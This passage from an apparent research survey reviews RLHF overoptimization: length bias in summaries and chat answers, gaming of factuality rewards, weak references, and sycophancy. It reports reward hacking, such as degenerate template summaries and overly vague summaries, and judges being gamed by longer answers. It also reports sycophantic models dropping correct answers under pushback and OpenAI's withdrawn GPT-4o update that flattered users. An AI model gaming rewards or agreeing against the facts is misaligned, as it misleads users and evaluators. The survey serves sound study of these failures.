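Stiennon and colleagues replaced word overlap with human judgment. They used 123,169 Reddit posts, each summarized by the person who wrote it, and kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens to limit the effect of length. The labelers they hired first read each summary without the post and wrote down what they took it to mean, which exposed ambiguous wording. Then they read the post and chose the better of two summaries. On a sample of these comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

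The researchers used about 65,000 of these comparisons for RLHF, with the reference score set at zero, and then asked labelers to compare the new summaries with the references. The labelers preferred the summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. For a feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was roughly 70%.

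The feedback-trained models also wrote longer summaries. To estimate how much of the preference came from length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the human choices, which has the form

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A preferred})}{P(\text{B preferred})} = q_A - q_B + c\,\log\frac{\text{length}_A}{\text{length}_B}$$

Here q is a quality score for each source of summaries and c is the effect of length. With the last term set to zero, the formula predicts what people would choose if both summaries were equally long. This adjustment lowered the rate at which people preferred the feedback models' summaries to the reference by about 5 percentage points, leaving the 6.7-billion-parameter model at about 65%. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over a supervised model of the same size.

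The correction assumes that a given ratio of lengths has the same effect for every model. A simpler check still supports the result, because the 6.7-billion-parameter model beat the references at every summary length the researchers examined. The correction may also discount some real quality, since a longer summary can include something the reader needs. Labelers rated the summaries on accuracy, coherence and coverage of the important points, and the feedback models improved on the supervised ones most in coverage. Labelers gave an overall score of 7 out of 7 to 45% of the 6.7-billion model's summaries and 23% of the references.

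Copying does not explain the win either. About 46% of the word pairs in the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries matched the post in order, slightly fewer than the 49% for the supervised model of the same size. The same group of labelers supplied both the training comparisons and the final votes, which remains a weakness because any taste they shared would have influenced both. However, the researchers' own judgments agreed with the labelers' final votes 73% of the time.

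ROUGE would have missed the improvement, since the feedback models scored slightly lower on it than the supervised models. Stiennon and colleagues also tested how often various measures picked the same summary as a labeler when both summaries came from the same 6.7-billion model:

| Measure | Supervised model's summaries | Feedback model's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 71% | 60% |
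| Reward model (6.7 billion) | 70% | 62% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 57% | 56% |
| ROUGE | 57% | 50% |

The feedback model's summaries were harder to tell apart, and even the labelers agreed less about them. ROUGE predicted the labelers' preferences no better than chance, while the reward model still predicted them about as well as a second labeler would. In another test, the researchers used best-of-n selection with up to 2,048 candidates. Summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower quality, than those chosen by the reward models.

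### Too much training on the same kind of reward

In the same study, Stiennon and colleagues also found a clear case of overoptimization when they trained a series of summarizers against an earlier reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, using weaker and weaker KL penalties. People at first liked the summaries more as optimization increased. Then their preference fell while the reward kept rising, and eventually the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with people's choices.

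The two main models had moved 14 and 18 nats from their starting points, but the study also includes samples from a model that had moved 250 nats. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended by begging for help. The summaries of posts about gymnastics, a roommate and a job search followed almost the same template, with the same misspellings. They still conveyed roughly what each post was about.

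Some of the final reward models' errors suggest how such a template could arise. The researchers added "What should I do?" to reference summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people do not post to ask for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered summary higher 66% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so only 25% of the time. The larger model was biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the new version higher only about two-thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about three-quarters of the time.

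### How good the references are

Many references are easy to beat. On CNN/Daily Mail, Stiennon and colleagues' labelers rated the reference summaries 5.54 out of 7 on average and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. Those sentences were about 50% longer than the references, but after a correction for length they still scored slightly higher, at 5.68.

The researchers suspected a mistake, so they looked at 143 of these comparisons. In 20 of them, a labeler had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, often because the highlights were meant for someone who had already seen the headline. Ten contained information not in the article. For a story about a technology company that hired pole-dancing robots for an event, the reference explained what the robots were made of and who created them, but mentioned neither the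 company nor the event.

A model can beat references like these without any feedback from people. T5, a Google model trained to imitate the CNN/Daily Mail highlights, averaged 5.92. It used beam search, which favors probable wording and can leave out the oddities of individual writers. It also copied far more from the articles, with about 69% of its word pairs matching the article in order, compared with 37% for the references.

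XSum, another widely used news dataset, takes the opening sentence of each BBC article as the summary and treats the rest as the article. Journalists often put facts in the opening sentence that they do not repeat, so the summary can contain facts that are missing from the article. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, asked three annotators to check 500 of these references against their articles. In 76.9% of them, all three marked at least one word as unsupported. This figure does not show how many references were false, because Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true and did not check them.

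Models trained on XSum also learned to add facts, but they lacked the journalists' knowledge. The most faithful of the four models that Maynez and colleagues tested put unsupported content in 73.1% of its summaries, close to the human rate. Annotators who checked those summaries against outside sources confirmed only about one in ten as true. Reproducing a feature of human writing as often as people do can therefore be harmful if the model can't reproduce what made the feature useful.

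*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of better references. The researchers paid six freelance writers $4 an article to summarize 100 articles from the two news datasets in about 50 words each. Other people rated a sample of these summaries on the same measures as the original references and the output of Instruct Davinci, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Faithfulness is the share of summaries that the article supports, and the other ratings run from 1 to 5.

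| Source | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |

The model did far better than the original references and about as well as the freelancers. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of similar length, people preferred the model's summaries and the freelancers' equally often overall. Individual judges had consistent preferences, but they agreed with one another barely more often than chance. The model kept exceeding its length limit, so the researchers had to ask it for 25 words to get summaries of the right length. It also copied much longer passages than the freelancers did. One judge had written some of the human summaries, mostly in original wording, but still preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time.

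The model's win over the original references was real, because its summaries were more accurate and more relevant. But the freelancers' results show that it did not beat the best that people can do. Stiennon and colleagues' result has the same limit, since their model beat summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts. They considered paying people to write a large set of high-quality summaries, but it would have cost too much.

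Poor references also affect models that learn from them. When Zhang and colleagues showed Instruct Davinci five XSum references as examples, its faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.77. The references distorted ROUGE too. Models with higher ROUGE-L tended to be less faithful when scored against the original XSum references, but more faithful when scored against the freelancers' summaries.

### Rewards for factual consistency

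If references contain unsupported facts, a developer can score a summary against the article instead, for example with an *entailment* classifier, a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. In Maynez and colleagues' data, an entailment score correlated with human judgments of faithfulness at 0.43, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the versions of ROUGE. But they warned that such a score is easy to game, because an article always entails its own first sentence. A model could score highly by copying, or by saying so little that it is rarely wrong.

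In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained models with such a classifier as the reward. They started with an 11-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate XSum references, and trained it with a KL penalty. For 100 articles, three people then answered yes-or-no questions about each summary.

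| Summaries | Classifier: supported | People: supported | People: covers the main points | People: concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum references | about 60% | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% |
| Imitation-trained model | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Entailment reward, stronger penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Entailment reward, weaker penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |

The classifier's figure for the references comes from the training set, and the rest of the table comes from test articles. The model with the weaker penalty outscored the references on the target metric, and people also rated it well above them on every measure in the table. The classifier greatly overestimated how many summaries the articles supported, but its estimate of the improvement was close. It scored the model with the weaker penalty 31 points above the imitation-trained model, and the gap in people's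 ratings was 29 points.

Roit and colleagues thought the reward might encourage copying, so they measured copying. The summaries used more words from the article, but a measure of the typical length of copied passages rose only from 0.79 to 0.98, too little to suggest that the model was copying whole sentences.

The model did become more cautious. Its average summary shrank from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens. For the model trained with the stronger penalty, the researchers examined 60 cases in which the classifier's verdict on a summary changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 cases, the new version dropped a detail, such as a time or a place. In another 13, it replaced a specific statement with a broader one, for example by saying that astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida".

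Readers did not seem to miss these details, but a smaller model with 220 million parameters and the same settings left out much more. It learned to write summaries half as long as the references. Roit and colleagues call this reward hacking. They suggest that larger models generalize better, and that starting from a larger model also makes the KL penalty more effective against uninformative summaries.

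Roit and colleagues also ran their classifier on the summaries that Stiennon and colleagues published. It classified 94.6% of the feedback-trained model's Reddit summaries as supported, about the same as the 94.1% for Roit and colleagues' own imitation-trained model. Training the model to write summaries that labelers prefer therefore does not seem to have made its summaries less accurate.

*Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning* (Chern, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used two other factuality scores. BARTScore measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the article, and DAE checks whether the article supports the grammatical relations in each summary sentence. On CNN/Daily Mail, a model trained on ROUGE had a DAE score of 36. A model trained on BARTScore scored 89 on DAE, almost exactly the same as a model trained on DAE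 itself. The BARTScore model was not trained on DAE, so this is good evidence that the improvement was not specific to one scorer.

Human raters also judged more of the summaries factual, with the share rising from 76% after ROUGE training to 99% after training with either factuality score. ROUGE-1 fell by about four points, and relevance fell from 4.17 to 3.96 with BARTScore and 4.04 with DAE. Chern and colleagues regard relevance as comparable, but a small loss would be expected if the model had become more cautious. They did not measure copying, which is a particular concern on this dataset because a copied sentence often makes a decent summary.

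More recent work tries to make factuality scores harder to exploit by combining them. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) argue that no single score is reliable enough to serve as a reward. They have a model write two nearly identical summaries of an article, such as the two most probable summaries from a beam search. One metric compares each summary's meaning with the article's, and another tests entailment. The pair goes into the training data only if both metrics score the same summary higher. The model then learns to make that summary more likely than the other.

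Using similar pairs makes differences in style or length less likely to decide the result. Ye and colleagues report consistent gains in factuality for four models with 406 million to 7 billion parameters, and they never saw the collapse in quality that can occur when a single score is the reward. But the agreement rule cannot remove an error that both metrics share. A copied sentence would score well on both, so the method's protection against copying comes mainly from the similarity of the pairs.

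Their measurements before this training also show how much a dataset can affect factuality scores. On AlignScore, another factuality metric, the older model GPT-J scored 59.7 after imitating XSum references and 89.6 after imitating Reddit ones. LLaMA-3.2, which had not trained on either set, scored 86.1 on XSum and 91.4 on Reddit. GPT-J probably scored low on XSum partly because the references it imitated contained unsupported facts.

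### How much information a summary should hold

A summary can also contain too much. Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) studied this in *From Sparse to Dense* with a method they call *chain of density*, which involves no training. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to write a vague summary of a news article and then rewrite it four times, each time adding one to three missing entities, such as people or places, without making it longer. They measured density as the number of distinct entities per token. Four of the authors read all five versions for each of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles, in random order, and chose the best.

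| Version | Entities per token | Share of first-place votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.089 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 0.129 | 30.8% |
| 3 | 0.148 | 23.0% |
| 4 | 0.158 | 22.5% |
| 5 | 0.167 | 15.5% |

The human references had a density of 0.151, and the summaries GPT-4 wrote when given an ordinary request for a short summary had a density of 0.122. The median vote went to the third version, so Adams and colleagues infer that people prefer a density of about 0.15, close to the human level.

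The votes are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Readers choosing at random would also have produced a median of version 3. The summaries people chose had an average density of about 0.142, compared with 0.138 for random choices. The most popular version was the second, which is clearly less dense than the human references. (The paper's text says that three of the four readers chose the first version most often, but its table shows that they chose the second.) The four readers also agreed little, with a kappa of 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

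The votes suggest that both extremes are worse than the middle. The vaguest version won far less than the 20% expected by chance, and the densest also won less than 20%. Adams and colleagues describe one case where adding the goal-scorers improved the summary of a football story, and another where adding more facts about a television network made a sentence awkward. GPT-4's own ratings fit this pattern, with informativeness rising until the fourth version and coherence falling at every step.

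A developer who rewarded a model for naming more entities could therefore push it past the best entity density, and the density of human-written summaries would be a sensible warning threshold. The CNN/Daily Mail references can set this threshold even though readers often rate them poorly, because a summary can include the wrong content but still have about the right amount of it.

### Evaluation when the reference is unreliable

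ROUGE remains useful in some settings. In *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems*, Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024) compared how different metrics and human judges ranked summarization systems by relevance. On CNN/Daily Mail articles, ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.59 with the human ranking, and a large language model acting as judge had 0.88. On long government reports, ROUGE-1 had 0.92 and the language model had 0.63, though that test covered only 12 systems.

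Gigant and colleagues also replaced some references with random sentences from the source, and ROUGE became less reliable as they replaced more of them. Adding a score that compares the summary directly with the important words in the source made ROUGE more robust. On the news articles, this combination raised the correlation from 0.59 to 0.80.

By 2026, much of the research on factuality compared summaries with their sources and no longer treated the reference as the answer. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) argues for this approach because a summary can score well on ROUGE and still be unfaithful. Ye and colleagues train without references and test their models with factuality metrics, ChatGPT as a judge, and ROUGE-L. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models, includes a test built from Maynez and colleagues' data, in which a model reads 1,250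 pairs of articles and summaries and decides whether each summary is faithful.

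## Longer answers and higher reward

Stiennon and colleagues kept their reference summaries short, and length still explained part of their model's lead. Chat assistants have no such limit. People comparing two answers tend to prefer the fuller one, and training on that mild preference can produce answers much longer than a person would write.

### From a mild preference to long answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied this process in three sets of paired answers. WebGPT has answers to general questions, with human votes. Stack has answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange and counts the one with more upvotes as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers under different prompts, one of which might ask for an unhelpful answer, so no person chose between them. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and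 63.1% of RLCD pairs.

A reward model can fit such data a little better by giving longer answers higher rewards. How much it relies on length depends on what else it learns. For most pairs, the reward models never learned to score one answer much higher than the other. Where they became confident, they usually favoured the longer answer, and most of their confident mistakes were on pairs where people had preferred the shorter one. The WebGPT reward model chose the answer people preferred only 61.5% of the time, but when it scored eight answers to the same question, its rewards had an average correlation of 0.72 with length.

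Reinforcement learning then amplifies the bias. Suppose a reward model had learned only that longer answers win 55.7% of the time. By the logistic formula, it would score the longer answer 0.23 points higher. Singhal and colleagues set β, the weight of the KL penalty, to 0.04. At that setting, fully optimizing the RLHF objective would multiply the ratio of the longer answer's probability to the shorter one's by about 300. Real training stops well before that point, but it pushes in that direction. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

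Reinforcement learning does not always lengthen answers. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness, it slightly favoured short answers, and optimizing for it did not make the output longer. Answers did get longer when they trained a model directly on the three sets of preferences, without a separate reward model. Both results suggest that the preference data are the main cause of longer answers.

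### How much of the gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues started from imitation-trained versions of Llama-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters. To separate length from other improvements, they sorted the answers from before and after reinforcement learning into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each bucket:

$$\text{non-length gain} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\text{ after}} - \bar r_b^{\text{ before}}\right)$$

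Here n_b is the number of answers in bucket b from both models, N is the total number of answers, and r̄ is the average reward. For example, suppose each model writes 100 answers that fall into just two buckets:

| Bucket | Answers before | Average reward before | Answers after | Average reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81–100 tokens | 80 | 0.0 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 181–200 tokens | 20 | 1.0 | 80 | 1.1 |

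The overall average rises by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9. Within each bucket it rises by only 0.1, so 14% of the total gain is not due to length. The other 0.6 comes from moving 60 of the 100 answers into a bucket where rewards are one point higher.

The real figures were:

| Dataset | Total reward gain | Non-length gain | Non-length share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |
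| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |

The 2% figure is imprecise because the WebGPT answers from before and after training overlapped little in length. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15%, although the total gain was only 0.20. On Stack, the starting model already wrote close to the maximum length, so it had less room to gain reward by writing more.

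Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

This reward is highest when the answer has exactly L tokens. They set L to 156 for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. As a simpler comparison, they drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. OpenAI language models, standing in for human judges, compared the results with ordinary answers from the starting model.

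| Dataset | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |

These are win rates over the supervised starting model, so they don't show that any of the models outscored people. The judges may also have favoured longer answers, but that cannot fully explain the win rates. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won less often than answers from the length-only model, which averaged 118. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to lengthen its answers by describing more. Without the penalty, the length-only model's answers averaged 167 tokens and won only 53% of the time.

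The experiment therefore shows that the learned reward added little beyond length, but some of the extra text may have been useful. One WebGPT question asked which of four mixtures a magnet could separate. The starting model chose paper and plastic cups. The model trained on the learned reward correctly chose iron and aluminium nails and explained why at length. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the same trained model expanded a one-sentence answer into a long paragraph, concluding that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

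### Chatbots and physicians

In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, 195 questions that verified physicians had answered on Reddit. Three health professionals compared each pair of replies without knowing who wrote which. They preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations, and rated 78.5% of its replies good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians'. The chatbot's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52.

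The chatbot's lead shrank when the physicians wrote more. Evaluators preferred it 71.4% of the time when the physician's reply was longer than the median, and 62.0% of the time when it was in the longest quarter. But this check does not make the replies equally long. The physicians' replies averaged 52 words overall, so the longest quarter averaged at most 208 words, and probably much less. The physicians who wrote most may also have taken more care. Ayers and colleagues warn that evaluators could have mistaken length for empathy. The evaluators were co-authors, and they did not rate accuracy separately.

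Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, reused 65 of the questions with 1,454 online participants, who each rated one reply. The participants also rated the chatbot higher for quality and empathy, even when told that a chatbot had written the reply. Separate coders, who did not know the source, found more medical information, reassurance and encouragement to follow up in the chatbot's replies. The physicians' replies seemed more rushed. The chatbot's extra text did have content, but nobody checked whether it was correct.

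Other studies suggest that physicians' replies were often too short and that writing more helps only up to a point. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters and AI replies 1,471, and readers were more satisfied with the AI replies. Satisfaction was higher for longer clinician replies, but length made no clear difference for AI replies. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated length from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as ideal. The physicians' replies averaged 2.4 and the language model's 3.4, so the model's replies were somewhat too long but slightly closer to the ideal than the physicians'.

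Longer answers do not always score higher. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, evaluators rated ChatGPT's answers about bowel disease more complete than doctors' answers but preferred them only 48.4% of the time. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* reports that physicians outperformed ChatGPT on questions about medicines, although the evaluators nearly always recognised the chatbot. The physicians wrote a median of 77 words and ChatGPT wrote 186. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information*, nurses answered 98.5% of questions correctly in a median of 25 words, while three chatbots answered 65% to 85% correctly in medians of 83 to 137 words.

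### Win rates at equal length

Developers often compare chat models with AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark of 805 instructions. A version of GPT-4 Turbo judges each model's answers against those of a baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how much the result depended on length. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

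Their correction estimates the win rate at equal length with a logistic regression like the one in the summarization study:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\left(q_{\text{model}} - q_{\text{baseline}} + \phi \tanh\frac{\text{difference in length}}{s} + d_x\right)$$

The q terms measure each model's quality, φ is the effect of length, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and d_x adjusts for the difficulty of instruction x. The tanh function levels off, so each extra word matters less as the length difference grows. The *length-controlled win rate* is the average prediction over all the instructions with the length term set to zero. If a model wins 60% of the time and length contributes 0.4 to the total inside σ, the corrected rate is about 50%.

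The correction narrowed the baseline model's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena is a website where users vote between anonymous models. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Many of the models that dropped furthest in the ranking were open ones trained with RLHF, which suggests that some had exploited the judge's preference for length.

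Developers can still influence the corrected score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by asking for different lengths. Dubois and colleagues found that cutting a model's weak answers down to a few characters raised its score from 3.7% to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length. Limiting how much the regression could attribute to length reduced the score to 12.2%.

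The effect of length also levels off in reward models. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. Reward rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore be wrong for at least part of the range.

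The same study shows that acceptable overall accuracy can hide length bias. A reward model built on Google's Gemma2-9B chose the answer people preferred in 66% of comparisons. Its accuracy was 81% when the preferred answer was the longer one, but only 48% when it was the shorter one. After Zhao and colleagues trained the reward model to be uncorrelated with the length-based prediction, its accuracy was 69% when the preferred answer was longer and 66% when it was shorter, and overall accuracy rose slightly.

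### When the extra length is information

As with the summaries, correcting for length can remove real quality. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer thorough explanations to brief, vague ones, and users sometimes ask for detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which two common corrections weakened the link between reward and length. But on prompts where people favoured the longer answer, the corrected reward models' failure rate more than doubled.

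However, readers do not always need more content. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and AI-generated answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The AI answers had a median of 31 words and four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the human answers. The longer answers contained more ideas, but the survey was meant to find out what people thought, and the AI answers raised different concerns from the human ones and were more similar to one another.

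To find out whether readers prefer longer answers for their length or their information, a researcher could write two longer versions of a short answer, one that adds relevant facts and one that only repeats the original in more words. If readers prefer the informative version to the padded one, they value the information. If they also prefer the padded version to the short original, length alone influences them. The researcher should then check that the added facts are correct and that they help, for example by testing whether patients who read the informative version know better when to go to a hospital.

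Comparisons with human answers can equalise length in two simple ways. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT’s Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, asked the chatbot to use about as many words as the human had. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) selected 167 pairs of articles of similar length. A model that still wins at equal length has some advantage besides length. If it no longer wins, the lost advantage could have been padding or useful detail, so the test with added facts is still needed.

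### Whether current models still write too much

Many models still write far more than the people they are compared with. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) compared models' answers with the target answers in several question-answering datasets. GPT-3 models wrote one to three times as much as the targets, GPT-4 models mostly three to ten times as much, and Llama-3.1 and Phi-3 models often more than ten times as much. In *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026), students' reflections on their coursework averaged 440 characters, while language models' averages ranged from 1,578 to 2,329. Neither comparison shows by itself that the models wrote too much, since the target answers can be single facts and students often write as little as they can.

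Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* by using 304 prompts for which a short answer is clearly enough. They wrote the shortest sufficient answer to each prompt and counted how many characters beyond that length 76 models produced. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered with one word, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 added facts about Jupiter's size. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest overall score, at 23 extra characters. GPT-5.2 came ninth with 87, mostly because it wrote long replies to vague messages such as "help".

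Newer models tended to write more, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 among 57 models, which could easily be chance. GPT-5's answers were a median of 8.5 characters longer than the shortest factual answers, so a capable model doesn't have to be wordy.

Some reward models now have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a wordier version of the correct answer. The wordier versions averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the original correct answers. An unbiased reward model would choose each correct version over the wrong answer equally often. An older model chose the original version no more often than chance but usually chose the wordier one. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training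 data to remove the preference for length, penalised wordiness and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a long correct one.

Language models that judge answers can still favour length. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), each doubling of an answer's length raised its rank by an average of 1.31 places, even when comparing answers to the same medical question ranked by the same judge. Some of the longer answers may have been better. But *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* tested three chatbots whose answers averaged 294 to 462 words, and human experts rated the longer answers slightly lower for quality and completeness. Length had almost no correlation with accuracy. The two studies used different questions and models, but a developer who selects models with an automatic judge should check whether experts also value the extra length.

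## Models that agree with people more than people do

People who ask about a quarrel or defend a wrong answer usually like to hear that they are right. A chat assistant trained on people's approval may therefore learn to agree too often, a fault known as *sycophancy*. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) defines it as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as affirming a user's view when that conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment. Agreement is not the target of this training, so an excess of it counts as overshoot.

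### Why training for approval can increase agreement

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one exchange, an assistant correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020. When the user doubted the answer, it apologised and switched to India. When challenged in this way, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. The assistants also commented more favourably on poems, arguments and maths solutions when users said they liked them.

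To look for a cause, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset that records which answer people found more helpful. They used GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted people's choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The effect was mild, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

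Shapira and colleagues worked out when training turns such a preference into more agreement. In a simple case of their result, a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees with probability p. The reward model scores every agreeing answer Δ points above every correction. If β is the weight of the KL penalty, fully optimizing the RLHF objective gives a new probability p′ with

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\, e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

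Suppose a model agrees with users 20% of the time before training, and agreeing answers earn a reward 0.1 higher than other answers, which means that people prefer the agreeing answer only 52.5% of the time. With the KL penalty coefficient β at 0.04, as in Singhal and colleagues' length experiments, full optimization would raise agreement to 75%. A model that started at 0.1% agreement would rise to only 1.2%.

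Shapira and colleagues then looked for such gaps in publicly available reward models. For each question that contained a user's mistaken belief, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Best-of-n selection increased agreement on those questions as n grew, and reduced it on the others. This could explain why some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased when Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2.

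Preference training may not be the only cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 open models at successive stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every model with later training did. That later training normally begins with imitating example answers, before any training on preferences.

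### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

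The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

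Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. But OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. None of its release tests tracked sycophancy. The user trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it partly measured the same signal that training had just raised and was not a held-out metric.

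Another weakness of thumbs ratings is that they come from the person who wrote the message. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that these ratings reward agreement more than independent raters' judgments do, because someone with a false belief tends to prefer an answer that agrees with it.

### How often models and people endorse an action

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, compared models with people on personal advice, where there is often no correct answer to check. Neither OpenAI nor Sharma and colleagues made this comparison. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen.

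The first of their three datasets has 3,027 requests for advice, each with a reply from a person. GPT-4o sorted every reply into one of four groups: explicit endorsement of what the asker had done or planned, explicit disapproval, implicit endorsement, and neutral or irrelevant. Two trained annotators often disagreed with each other about the last two groups, so the main score leaves those out:

$$\text{endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{explicit endorsements}}{\text{explicit endorsements} + \text{explicit disapprovals}}$$

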